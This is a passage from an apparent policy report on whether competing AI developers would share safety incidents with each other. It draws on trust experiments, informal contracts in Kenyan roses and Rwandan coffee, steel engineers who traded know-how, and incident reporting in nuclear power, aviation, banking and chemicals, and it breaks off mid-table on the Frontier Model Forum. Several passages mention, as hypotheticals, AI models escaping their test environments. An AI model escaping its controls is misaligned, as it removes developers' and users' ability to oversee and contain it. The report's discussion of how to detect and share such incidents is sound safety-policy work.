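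The percentages are therefore a poor forecast of how often companies would share incidents. The effects of changing the payoffs or the information are more likely to carry over to companies, because they appear across many experiments with different procedures. In one experiment relevant to serious incidents, Rojas had players act as sellers whose temptation to cheat rose and fell with demand. They cooperated less when demand was high, as Rotemberg and Saloner's theory of cartels predicts, and more again when it fell. Companies might likewise resume routine sharing after hiding something serious, although, unlike the players, they could not foresee when a rival would lapse.

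The experimenters also defined cooperation for the players, as pressing a button or supplying a certain level of effort. AI developers would have to decide for themselves whether a near miss was "relevant", and might suspect that a partner had read the word differently. This alone should make real agreements harder to keep.

In most of these games, cooperating did not make the partner a stronger competitor. The experiment by Ganglmair and Holcomb is closer to the developers' situation in this respect, because its players decided whether to share a valuable idea with a rival. But a valuable idea reflects well on its owner, and the players did not have to admit that anything of theirs had failed.

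## Field studies of trust between firms

Some firms deal with each other for years on promises that no court would enforce. A broken promise can cost a firm much of a season's income, far more than the few dollars a student can lose in a laboratory experiment. Economists have studied such firms mainly among buyers and suppliers in developing countries, where shipping records and surveys show who kept their word. A smaller group of studies covers engineers at rival American steel companies who gave each other technical help without payment. The steel companies resemble AI developers more closely, but their dealings are less well recorded.

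### The largest temptation a promise survives

Kenya's rose growers can send their flowers to the Dutch auctions, which certify quality and make sure the grower gets paid, or sell directly to a foreign wholesaler, usually at a steady price all year. Courts are little help in direct sales because a buyer could refuse to pay, claiming the roses had arrived in poor condition, and the grower could not prove otherwise. Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015), in *The Value of Relationships*, surveyed 74 growers and found that only 32 had a written contract with their main buyer. Fewer than a third of those contracts covered volumes, quality and delivery dates.

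According to Microeconomic Insights' *The value of international business relationships*, "a relationship is only as valuable as the largest temptation it can resist", and the auctions make it possible to measure the temptation to break a promise. Suppose a grower has promised a buyer 100,000 roses for Valentine's Day at 11 cents each, and the auction price has risen to 20 cents. The grower could make an extra €9,000 by sending the roses to the auction. If the roses arrive, the buyer could save €11,000 by refusing to pay. If both keep their word, their future dealings must be worth at least €9,000 to the grower and €11,000 to the buyer, a total of €20,000, which is what the roses would fetch at auction.

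Macchiavello and Morjaria applied this method to customs records of all Kenyan rose exports over four years. For each grower-buyer pair, they found the week when the roses traded would have fetched the most at auction, which was Valentine's week for about 40 per cent of pairs. By this measure, the average relationship was worth at least 3.8 times what the pair traded in an average week.

The true value was probably not much higher. When the auction price in the peak week was 10 per cent above what firms could have expected, they traded about 9 per cent fewer roses, so the total temptation hardly changed. Firms would behave this way if they were already promising as much as the relationship could support. They kept the relationship going by trading less, much as the cartel in Rotemberg and Saloner's model keeps going by lowering its prices in a boom.

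The same reasoning could set a minimum value for a sharing arrangement between AI developers. If A tells B about a jailbreak and loses 4 as a result, the relationship must be worth at least 4 to A. The minimum depends on A's largest single loss, so a hundred more such disclosures would leave it at 4, while one that lost A 20 would raise it to 20. But an outsider would have to know how much A lost from each disclosure, and AI developers have no published auction prices from which to work that out.

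### Whose orders to fill in a crisis

In January 2008, after a disputed presidential election, ethnic violence broke out in some of Kenya's rose-growing regions but not in others. None of the 74 growers surveyed had expected it. Growers in the affected regions were missing half their workers on average and could replace very few. They could not supply all their buyers, so they had to decide which ones to let down.

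The growers protected their direct buyers. Auction sales fell by about half, while deliveries to direct buyers fell by only about 16 per cent, even though most of those buyers paid less than the auction price. Growers that sold only to direct buyers also kept more of their workers than those that sold only at auction, after Macchiavello and Morjaria adjusted for other differences between the firms. This suggests the direct sellers made costly efforts to keep picking.

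A grower's reliability in serving a particular buyer rose with the number of past shipments to that buyer up to about 500, roughly three years of trade at the average pace, and then declined. Growers outside the affected regions showed no such pattern.

Macchiavello and Morjaria explain this by what buyers believe. A new relationship is worth little, so a grower has little reason to make sacrifices for it. As deliveries continue, the buyer becomes more confident in the grower, the relationship becomes more valuable, and the grower has more to lose by failing. After several hundred deliveries, the buyer is convinced that the grower is reliable, and one failure in a crisis would hardly change its opinion. The final decline is the less certain part of the finding, because only about a quarter of the 94 relationships in the affected regions were past the turning point.

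If AI developers behave in the same way, a company whose model escapes will be least likely to warn a rival it has only just begun sharing with. A sharing arrangement would therefore offer little protection if companies set it up shortly before a serious incident. Rose buyers knew about the violence, so they could tell that a grower who failed to deliver might have a good excuse, an advantage that a rival developer may lack.

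### One more coffee mill

In *Competition and Relational Contracts in the Rwanda Coffee Chain* (2020), Macchiavello and Morjaria studied how competition affects such relationships between coffee farmers and the mills that process their crop. Before the harvest, a mill may lend a farmer money or provide supplies. At harvest, the farmer may deliver coffee cherries and receive part of the payment later. After the harvest, the mill may help with loans for expenses such as school fees.

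Either side can cheat, the farmer by accepting a loan and then selling the crop to another mill, and the mill by withholding the late payment. In a later survey, a third of the farmers who reported late payments said that a mill had failed to make one. Farmers want late payments because they have few other ways to save. Without late payments, farmers process some of their cherries at home and sell the coffee when they need cash, which earns them about 140 francs per kilogram of cherries instead of 200.

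Macchiavello and Morjaria surveyed nearly every mill operating in 2012 and about five farmers near each one. They combined the answers into an index of how much mills and farmers relied on informal promises. The average mill had about six competitors within 10 km. Simply comparing mills that had many competitors with mills that had few could mislead, because new mills might open next to badly run ones.

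To avoid this problem, Macchiavello and Morjaria used a plan for siting mills that nobody had carried out. In the early 2000s, engineers listed what makes a good site, such as a road within 1 km and a spring slightly uphill, but lacked the map data to apply their criteria. The researchers assembled the data and scored every square kilometre of the country. They then compared mills whose immediate surroundings were equally suitable but whose outer ring, 5 to 10 km away, differed in how suitable it was for competitors. The outer ring's score was unrelated to farmers' other jobs, wages and savings accounts, so it probably affected the mills only through competition.

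| Outcome | Effect of one more mill within 10 km |
|---|---|
| Use of informal promises | Down 0.28 standard deviations |
| Mill's processing cost per kilogram | Up about 7% |
| Mill's use of its capacity | Down 7.5% |
| Quality of the mill's coffee | Down 0.15 standard deviations |
| Price farmers received at harvest | Up about 1% |
| Farmers' revenue from coffee | Down about 8% |

Both farmers and mills were worse off. Farmers had more mills to choose from, but they sold a smaller share of their crop to mills overall because they could no longer count on being paid later. The fall in revenue is less certain than the other results, but farmers near more mills were also less satisfied with their work.

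Competition caused harm in two ways. A farmer with another mill nearby had a better alternative, and so was more tempted to break a promise. A mill that lost business also became less profitable and less likely to survive, which made its promises worth less even to farmers the new mill could not reach. To separate these effects, Macchiavello and Morjaria divided the area around each mill into quarters. A new competitor in the farmer's own quarter lowered the index by 0.34 standard deviations, while one in another quarter lowered it by 0.22. This suggests that lower profits caused most of the harm, although some farmers may also have been able to sell to mills in other quarters.

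For AI developers, the first effect corresponds to a better fallback and the second to a lower discount factor. If a new competitor takes enough of B's business to threaten its survival, A has less reason to believe B's promises, even if the newcomer never shares anything with A. The coffee study leaves out a third effect, because a mill does not compete with its own farmers. When two developers become closer rivals, each loses more by helping the other, so competition could harm their relationship more than it harmed those between mills and farmers in Rwanda.

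Macchiavello and Morjaria stress that they measured the effect of adding a competitor where there were already several, and they do not recommend monopoly. The effect was weaker for coffee mills with fewer than four competitors, so the result may be a poor guide to an industry with two or three leading companies. VoxDev's *The dangers of emerging-market competition* extends the warning to other emerging economies and global supply chains that run on relational contracts, but these settings still differ from that of rival software companies.

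Competition has also had the opposite effect. When a new ice manufacturer entered the market in Sierra Leone, fishermen, who need ice for their catch, became more productive and consumers paid less for fish (Ghani and Reed, 2017). Macchiavello and Morjaria suggest that the results differ because only the customer can break the promise when a supplier gives credit, while in Rwanda both sides could cheat. Suppliers may then compete by offering more generous credit. An agreement between two developers to share incidents is more like the Rwandan case, since either developer can cheat.

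An older study of informal credit in Vietnam, by McMillan and Woodruff (1999), fits the general theory. According to Macchiavello and Morjaria, it found that longer relationships were associated with more credit between firms, and that firms' outside options affected whether informal agreements could last. But it compared different firms at one point in time, so the firms that received more credit may have been more trustworthy from the start.

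### Engineers who helped their rivals

Minimills make steel by melting scrap in electric furnaces. By the 1980s, many American minimills competed directly with their neighbours. For *Cooperation Between Rivals*, von Hippel (1988) interviewed managers at eleven minimill companies, including the four largest. Managers at ten said their staff routinely traded technical know-how with other companies, sometimes including direct rivals. Some companies had trained a competitor's workers for free or sent their own people to help set up unfamiliar equipment.

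A trade typically began when an engineer with a problem telephoned someone at another company whom they had met at a conference. The second engineer refused if the answer was vital to their own company's competitive position, but helped if it was merely useful and the caller seemed able to return the favour one day. Nobody kept accounts, but people who received help felt strongly obliged to repay it. A manager at Chaparral, one of the largest minimills, said that if another company did not let Chaparral's staff visit its plant, "we won't let them in".

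The eleventh company, Quanex, allowed no plant visits and did not trade information. It believed it had nothing to learn from the others, though some of them disagreed. It also made specialty steel, saw other specialty producers as its real competitors, and said secrecy was normal among them. The belief that it had nothing to learn from others would also keep a clear leader among AI developers out of a sharing arrangement.

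Von Hippel explained the trading as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, like the one between A and B. Trading is profitable in the long run if a company gains more from using a rival's know-how (the gain *b* in the earlier examples) than it loses by giving up exclusive use of its own (the cost *c*). This explanation also covers trades of unrelated tips, whereas Stein's model, in which rivals pass improvements back and forth, requires ideas that build on each other.

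### What they shared and what they kept

Most of what the engineers traded was convenient but not essential. At one manufacturer of waferboard, a product similar to plywood, wood kept jamming a machine. Competitors had solved the problem by controlling the wood's moisture, and they explained how. The company could have lived with the jams or found the answer itself, so its rivals gave up little by helping.

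Companies tried to keep to themselves anything that gave them a lasting advantage. One minimill had found a way to roll a shape that no competitor could make, and for several years it earned an extra $140 a ton from it, when a ton of wire rod cost about $284 to produce (in 1981). The company apparently lost this advantage when its production staff explained the method to a competitor at a trade meeting, which infuriated its sales department.

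Sharing also depended on timing. Aerospace engineers normally shared most know-how freely, but they stopped when their companies were about to compete for an important government contract and resumed after the contract was decided. A rival could have worked out the same answer alone given enough time, but not shortly before a deadline. AI developers might stop sharing incidents before a rival launches a new model, which is when a warning could prevent the most harm.

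A larger survey, Schrader's *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms* (1990), supports these accounts. It drew answers from 294 technical managers at American minimills and specialty steel companies, 83 per cent of whom had given information to someone at another steel company in the previous year. To learn why managers granted some requests and refused others, Schrader asked half of them about the last request they had granted and half about the last one they had refused. The managers described 119 granted requests and 85 refusals. Another 43 had no refusal to describe.

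Managers were more likely to help if the caller was technically knowledgeable, could have found the answer elsewhere, or would be more willing to help them in future. They were less likely to help if the two companies were direct competitors or if the information was important to their own company. Even so, about 29 per cent of the cases in which they helped probably involved a competitor. Sattler and Schrader (1998), in *Informal Cooperation in the US and Germany*, surveyed 438 steel managers and found that those in Germany were in touch with people at other companies even more often than those in the United States.

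In Schrader's study, steel company managers seemed readier to share know-how on matters where their companies hardly competed, which included maintenance tips and ways to meet safety and environmental rules. The effect was statistically significant only when Schrader used estimates to fill in missing answers. Von Hippel also thought rivals could gain by telling each other about hazards, such as the dangers of dioxin in the chemical industry, but gave this only as an example.

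A firm can give advice on meeting a safety rule much more easily than it can describe its own accident. Some AI developers also compete on safety, which makes knowledge of a better safeguard more like the know-how about product quality that Schrader considered especially sensitive in the steel industry.

### Why individuals did the trading

Senior managers at the minimills knew about the trading and set general guidelines, but left each decision to their engineers. Von Hippel argues that this made trading take little effort. An engineer could judge during a telephone call how much a piece of advice mattered to each company, and most advice was worth too little to justify negotiating a licence. The caller could test the advice by trying it, and the person answering could tell from the questions whether the caller knew enough to be useful later. In the oil and chemical industries, where a single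 piece of know-how can be worth a great deal, companies may prefer formal licences.

Engineers may also have had a personal motive, since helping people at other companies may make it easier to get a job there. But von Hippel points out that nobody wants to hire a person who betrays an employer's vital secrets. This would encourage engineers to share minor information and keep the vital secrets, which also suits their companies. Schrader found signs that companies whose employees took part in these exchanges performed better, but this may be because successful companies have more information to offer.

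Von Hippel and Schrader (1996) report in *"Managed" informal information trading* that many managers nonetheless fear losses if employees trade know-how without supervision or records. The paper examines the scouts of oil exploration companies as a managed version of such trading.

If engineers at rival AI companies talk to each other as the steel engineers did, a jailbreak would suit this kind of exchange, because the recipient can test it within minutes. A company that required legal approval for every such message would lose much of the speed that made trading worthwhile for the steel engineers. But lawyers and executives would decide whether to share an escape that damaged a customer's systems, and the steel studies offer little evidence about how they would make that decision.

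### What a rival cannot see

In most of these settings, a broken promise soon becomes obvious to the person it harms.

| Setting | Who deals with whom | What the injured side sees |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan roses | Grower and foreign buyer | The flowers or the payment do not arrive |
| Rwandan coffee | Farmer and mill | The crop or the late payment does not arrive |
| American steel | Engineers at companies that may be rivals | The other engineer refuses to help, or the advice does not work |
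| AI developers | Direct rivals | Often nothing |

Trust grows more slowly when withheld findings often go unnoticed. In Macchiavello and Morjaria's model of the rose trade, a buyer becomes more confident in a grower with each delivery, because an unreliable grower would probably have failed by then. Suppose developer A thinks developer B is equally likely to be reliable or to be a company that withholds a finding in one round out of five. If A would notice every withheld finding, ten rounds without noticing one raise its confidence in B from 50 to 90 per cent. If A would notice only one in five, those ten rounds raise its confidence to 60 per cent, and it needs 54 rounds to reach 90. With monthly exchanges, that would take four and a half years.

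The studies also concentrate on places where trust had already developed. The rose study covers pairs of firms that had traded at least 20 times in the previous 20 weeks, and steel minimills were an unusually open industry. In shorter interviews in other industries, von Hippel and his students found that know-how trading was rare or absent among makers of powdered-metal parts and producers of a biological enzyme. The steel evidence therefore shows that direct rivals can help each other for years without a contract, but it can't be used to estimate reliably how often they will.

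Unlike AI developers, the steel engineers were answering questions. An engineer who asks for help knows whether the other person gave it, but a developer that has never heard of a particular jailbreak does not know to ask about it, so its rival has to volunteer the warning. Developers could rely less on volunteered warnings by regularly asking each other specific questions, such as whether a model has ever escaped a certain kind of test environment. A rival that wanted to hide an incident would then have to refuse to answer or lie, and both are riskier than saying nothing when no one has asked.

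In steel, too, the company with the problem made the call. Schrader describes a superintendent who could not get a new casting machine to work properly and phoned someone at a direct competitor that used the same equipment. The call revealed a failure but also brought a solution. An AI developer that cannot explain why its model misbehaved has a similar reason to ask its rivals whether they have seen the same thing. Once it has found and fixed the cause, it no longer has that reason to contact them, although they may still need the warning.

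## How other industries share safety failures

American steel engineers gave their rivals useful advice, but they rarely had to admit that their own plant had come close to a disaster. Nuclear operators and airline pilots regularly admit to near-disasters, and special organisations collect their reports and pass on the lessons. Banks and chemical companies have similar organisations, but these have produced fewer visible results.

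| Industry | Who tells whom what | What protects the teller | What silence risks | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Staff from other plants inspect each plant, and the industry's safety institute circulates the lessons | Lessons carry no plant names, and few people see the grades | A poor grade, dearer insurance, a shutdown by the regulator | Large safety gains, but regulation tightened too |
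| Aviation | Pilots, controllers and others report mistakes and hazards to NASA, which issues warnings | Confidentiality and limits on punishment | Losing those limits on punishment | About 11,000 reports a month, but no count of accidents prevented |
| Banking (cyberattacks) | Banks send details of attacks to a shared centre, which alerts the others | Anonymity and some legal protection | Usually nothing | Weak |
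| Chemicals | Companies send their trade association an assessment of their own progress | Nobody outside checks the assessment | Mild pressure from other executives | Members cut pollution no faster than other companies |

### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, the American utilities that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees (1994) reports that officials remembered each utility as an "island unto itself" before the accident. Afterwards the utilities understood that the worst-run plant could ruin even well-run ones, because the public might turn against nuclear power altogether.

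INPO inspects plants rather than relying on them to volunteer their failings. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011), a chapter from the official inquiry into the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, describes the inspections as they were in 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. A team of about 20 inspected each site every two years. Roughly a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for a single inspection. The team spent two weeks at the plant and another three or four weeks on preparation and the report. INPO posted the most useful lessons on a private website without naming the plant. It also writes up individual events with recommendations for other plants, as one of its executives explained to the American Nuclear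 Society in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*.

INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. A 5 meant problems serious enough to shut the plant, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At an annual conference, INPO's president showed the 26 chief executives every site's grade in a private room. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain the grade on the spot. At dinner, in front of everyone at the conference, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

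In laboratory experiments, people in anonymous groups can let the others down without facing consequences. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) avoids this by naming plants when it grades them, though it shows the grades only to people who can put pressure on a poor performer or lend it staff. INPO shares lessons with the whole industry without naming the plant involved, so a plant loses little when others learn from its mistake.

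The plants' mutual insurer could see the grades and charged lower premiums to the sites with the best ones. No utility had tried to leave INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that its oversight was equally good, and it might have lost its cover.

INPO could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can close a plant. The two met four times a year, and INPO told the agency about any serious problems at particular plants. In December 1984, INPO's inspectors began reporting widespread safety failings at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and letters, but this pressure from peers was not enough to get a satisfactory response. INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown, and an INPO panel then condemned the owner's plan for restarting the plant. Several top executives lost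 their jobs in 1988, more than three years after the first reports.

According to a presentation at the think tank CSIS, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and it gained more authority only after a review by senior executives.

The American nuclear industry's safety record improved greatly over INPO's first three decades. The Deepwater Horizon commission notes that plants had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns each year, and that radiation accident rates fell to a sixth of their 1980s level. It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its oversight after Three Mile Island. In an MIT thesis, *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations*, Khan tried to isolate INPO's effect with a computer simulation of a utility. But the results of a simulation depend on its author's assumptions about how utilities learn, so they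 cannot settle how much INPO contributed.

In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, a problem that both INPO and the NRC had missed for years. The Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether an institute funded by the industry can be impartial.

Even people who admire INPO doubt that other industries could copy it. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis 2015), a talk by INPO's former head, attributes this to several unusual circumstances. The industry had suffered a single transforming accident. Utilities mostly served their own regions, so they competed less than other companies do, and they used nearly identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect. None of this is true of AI developers, which sell to the same customers worldwide and guard their methods closely.

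Some of these conditions are missing among new nuclear companies. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Many newcomers have novel designs, and they have not yet seen INPO save money. Established operators have seen these savings, since recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. But many start-ups are also years away from generating electricity, and one of the nine, Oklo, hoped to join as early as 2026. Insurers may persuade others to join, because they refer to INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

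The offshore oil industry resembles AI more closely, because its companies use varied and fast-changing technology that they want to keep from each other. The Deepwater Horizon commission wanted the industry to create a safety institute like INPO, but noted fears that inspections would reveal trade secrets and that cooperation would lead to antitrust claims. The commission also insisted that the institute be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote the industry's safety standards and also lobbied for it. One industry representative told the commission that those standards had become the "lowest common denominator", which almost every operator could already meet.

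### Aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but it had no regular way to warn TWA's.

NASA traces its Aviation Safety Reporting System to this crash. The system opened in April 1976, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for it. The FAA left the collection of reports to NASA because it realised that people would not trust a system run by the agency that could punish them, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. NASA has no power over pilots' licences, so it could collect the reports neutrally.

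Individuals submit the reports, not airlines. Most are from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and other aviation staff. NASA keeps their identities confidential, sends warnings to whoever can fix the problem, and publishes lessons for everyone else. A pilot who reports a confusing runway sign can help every airline that uses the airport, without asking their employer for permission.

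FAA rules also bar the agency from using a report to punish the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it will still waive the penalty as long as the mistake was inadvertent, the person reported it to NASA within ten days, and the FAA had not found that person in violation during the previous five years. Pilots are not penalized for failing to report, but a pilot who has strayed from the assigned altitude has a selfish reason to file, because a controller may have noticed and a report can prevent a penalty.

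The system has received over 2.3 million reports and now receives more than 10,000 a month, according to NASA's *CALLBACK* newsletter. The monthly average for the first part of 2025 was about 11,000, according to the *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) from ACSF, a safety foundation for charter operators. Few reports lead to a specific warning. General Aviation News reported in *More than 100000 NASA reports expected to be filed in 2023* (2023) that officials expected more than 100,000 reports and about 243 alert notices that year. That is roughly one notice for every 400 reports.

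NASA has sometimes had too few staff to sort through so many reports. InvestigateWest reported that when Linda Connell directed the system, about ten part-time experts read every report within three days but fully processed only 20 per cent. Funding had not risen since 1997. An exchange between AI developers could also be short of staff if it received thousands of reports of minor jailbreaks.

The number of reports is good evidence that aviation staff trust the system, but much weaker evidence that the system prevents accidents. It also doesn't show how common a hazard is, because people choose what to report. The charter operators' own reporting scheme shows how hard such numbers are to interpret. Its 292 members filed 1,072 reports in the first half of 2025, an average of fewer than four each, and the monthly total fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. ACSF suggests that better weather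 and safer flying explain much of the fall, but acknowledges that members may simply have reported less. If AI developers began to tell each other about fewer incidents, outsiders would not know whether fewer were happening or developers were sharing less.

Airlines themselves began to pool data on a large scale in 2007, through the FAA's Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme. They contribute recordings from aircraft and reports from staff to MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, which looks for hazards that no single airline would notice. An airline can compare itself with the whole industry but cannot see a named competitor's record. As with NASA's system, each company needs to trust the collector and the FAA's promises much more than it needs to trust its rivals.

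### Banks and cyberattacks

Most large American industries have an information sharing and analysis centre, a body through which companies warn each other about cyberattacks. In 1998 the government encouraged industries to create these centres, and the financial industry's opened the following year. A bank that finds a malicious email or program can send the details to the centre, which passes them to other members and can leave out the bank's name. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 added some legal protection for companies that share such information.

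Banks have good reasons to share information about attacks. They face the same attackers, and a thief who fails at one bank will probably try another. A bank can also report a blocked attack without admitting failure. Reporting a successful attack is harder because it may alarm customers and lead to lawsuits.

The weakness of these centres is free riding. If a centre sends its alerts to every member, a bank that never contributes learns as much from them as one that always does. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which few companies notified their industry's centre of incidents. The survey comes from early in the centres' history, so it is a poor guide to how many members contribute today, but it does show that setting up a centre was not enough to get most companies to share.

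For AI developers, a jailbreak is the closest equivalent to a blocked attack, since outsiders may try the same wording on every company's model. Even for attacks like these, security specialists do not think the existing channels are good enough. The leaders and experts who contributed to *AI Security Priorities* ranked better sharing of information and incidents second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness among the priorities they considered.

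### Chemicals

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans already disliked the chemical industry, and over the 1980s the share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 to 14 per cent. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. Members promised to follow more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, accidents and emergency planning.

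Members met often to compare notes and help each other improve, but nobody checked whether they kept their promises. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the result to the association. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could in principle expel a member, but it had never done so by the time of King and Lenox's study, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

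King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the toxic chemical emissions that American law requires plants to report, with data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, and gave more weight to the more poisonous chemicals. For each plant, they estimated how much pollution was normal for its size and type of product in each year, and measured how far the plant was above or below that level. They averaged these differences across each company's plants to give the company a score, and compared how quickly the scores of members and non-members improved.

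Companies that polluted more than was normal for their line of business were more likely to be members of the programme. Members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but there was still no sign that membership helped. The industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period. These cuts sped up after 1990, but only among companies outside the programme.

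The second, more cautious comparison relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Companies may also have joined because they were already struggling to cut pollution, which would make the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this problem in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, using data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. They used facts about a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. For instance, a company that already has to clean up a plant in New Jersey can join Responsible Care more cheaply, but this should not directly affect emissions from its Louisiana plant.

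They too found that membership did not reduce pollution on average. In some versions of the analysis, air pollution from members' plants was 7 to 9 per cent worse, relative to plant size, than from comparable plants. Typical plants were improving by about 6 per cent a year, so membership would have undone about a year's progress.

King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care hid poor performers. A company with a poor record could join, look the same as the careful companies, and then make less effort. The industry was worried about its reputation, which a trade association can protect by changing what people think instead of what companies do. The Deepwater Horizon commission viewed the program more favorably, citing an analysis in which leading firms' executives successfully pressed lagging firms to comply. Such pressure does not seem to have reduced pollution, but it may have improved things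 that these studies did not measure, such as emergency planning.

Neither study is about candour, and a company that pollutes heavily can still tell its competitors frankly about its accidents. But a developer in an AI safety group would face the same temptation, because it could enjoy the reputation of a member while sharing only trivial findings. Outsiders would find this harder to expose. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because the law made every plant publish its emissions, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

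### How much was trust

Trust between competitors seems to have mattered least in aviation, where pilots rely on NASA and on legal limits to punishment. It mattered more in nuclear power, where executives met every year and lent each other staff. But the nuclear industry also had inspectors, an insurer and a regulator that Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Responsible Care had many meetings between peers but none of these supports, and it had the worst results. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and do not compete with it.

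Four industries are too few to prove which feature mattered most, because they differ in many other ways. But the repeated game shows why several features together can achieve much more than one alone. Suppose again that a developer gains 10 by hearing a rival's finding and loses 4 by sharing its own, and that its rival discovers only one in five of the findings the developer withholds. Confidentiality and limits on punishment, as in aviation, might halve the loss from sharing. Inspections like INPO's might expose half of all withheld findings. Higher insurance premiums might cost a company 10 in every round after its rival catches it and stops sharing.

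| Arrangement | Lowest δ that sustains sharing |
|---|---|
| No support | 0.77 |
| Sharing costs 2 instead of 4 | 0.56 |
| Inspectors expose half of all silences | 0.57 |
| A company caught withholding also loses 10 a round | 0.56 |
| All three | 0.18 |

With all three, even a fairly impatient company would keep sharing. These numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. A company has little reason to fear staying silent about an incident unless others are likely to find out and penalize it. Under Responsible Care, an executive who exaggerated a company's progress faced neither discovery nor a penalty.

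Relationships still matter because an insurer can charge more for a nuclear plant that hides its problems, but it cannot make the staff tell a visitor what nearly went wrong last month. The people who inspect a plant for INPO know that colleagues from other plants will soon inspect their own, which gives them a reason to be thorough and fair.

### Are AI developers like airlines?

AI executives have compared their companies to airlines, which compete for passengers but share what they learn about safety. Whether the comparison holds depends on whether airlines compete on safety, whether others can see airlines' safety failures, and whether an airline loses an advantage by sharing a lesson.

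Airlines mostly compete on price, routes and service. Passengers could hardly choose between major airlines by their accident records, because fatal accidents are so rare. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026), which covers aircraft certified to carry more than 14 passengers, lists 12 worldwide in 2025 and 15 in 2024. Deaths nevertheless rose from 271 to 453, including people on the ground, so even a year's worldwide total is a poor measure of how safe flying is.

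A crash at one airline also frightens the customers of the others. In the 1950s, when the United States had 14 or 15 major accidents a year, only 20 per cent of Americans were willing to fly, according to the Deepwater Horizon commission. By 1991 there were four or five a year, although airlines operated at least ten times as many flights, so the risk per flight had fallen by more than 95 per cent. Shared reports can explain only part of this decline, because NASA's reporting system began only in 1976 and better aircraft and navigation also helped. But the whole industry gained from the improvement, which gave each airline a reason to help the others.

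Some AI developers, such as Anthropic, do compete on safety, and business customers may prefer a model that leaks less data or is harder to trick. The comparison with airlines therefore fits catastrophes, which would hurt every developer, better than everyday failures, which may send customers to a rival.

Airlines cannot hide a crash, because it leaves wreckage and victims, and government investigators publish what they find. Near misses are less visible, but people who work for other organizations often witness them. If two aircraft come too close, both crews and a controller may know, and any of them can report it to NASA. When an AI model escapes its test environment without causing harm, perhaps only its developer's own staff will know. The comparison with aviation is weakest here, since much of pilots' motivation to report a mistake comes from the chance that someone else will report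 it first.

An airline loses almost no competitive advantage by sharing a typical safety lesson. Its competitors fly the same models of aircraft into the same airports, so a warning about a faulty valve or a confusing approach is useful to all of them and doesn't help any airline take customers from another. Similarly, an AI developer gives up little by warning others about a jailbreak that works on every company's model, but it gives up more by explaining its best fix.

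Self-driving car companies carry passengers, as airlines do, but they guard their crash records from each other. Unlike airlines, they are still developing the technology they hope to sell, and so are AI developers.

An AI developer both designs and operates its product, so it is as much like an aircraft manufacturer as an airline. The Deepwater Horizon commission praised the arrangement that let Boeing's own engineers approve technical data on the FAA's behalf. Two of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft later crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing did not tell pilots until after the first crash about the software that forced the aircraft's nose down. Pilots could not report a problem with software they did not know existed, and an AI developer's customers often cannot report problems for the same reason.

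## What AI developers have shared with each other

Since March 2025, six AI developers have had a private channel for warning each other about safety problems. The Frontier Model Forum, which runs the channel, has outlined the rules and briefly described the first year. There is also a public record of OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other's models, and some evidence of contact between employees of competing companies.

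### The Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications* page. The founders wanted it to set up a secure way to share information, but the members did not sign an information-sharing agreement until 20 months after the launch. The Forum says in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that it spent a year working out with its members' experts and lawyers what they could share and what legal protections they needed.

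Before the agreement, the Forum tried sharing lessons from work that members were publishing anyway. Anthropic had published several jailbreaks, and OpenAI had published reports on the threats it was seeing. The Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies about both. Anthropic and OpenAI gave up little by this, and starting with low stakes is recommended in models of how trust develops. But the Forum may have started this way only because the lawyers had not finished the agreement.

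All six companies are parties to the agreement, as the Forum's executive director told a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026). The agreement covers three categories of information.

| Category | The Forum's examples | What a company reveals by sharing |
|---|---|---|
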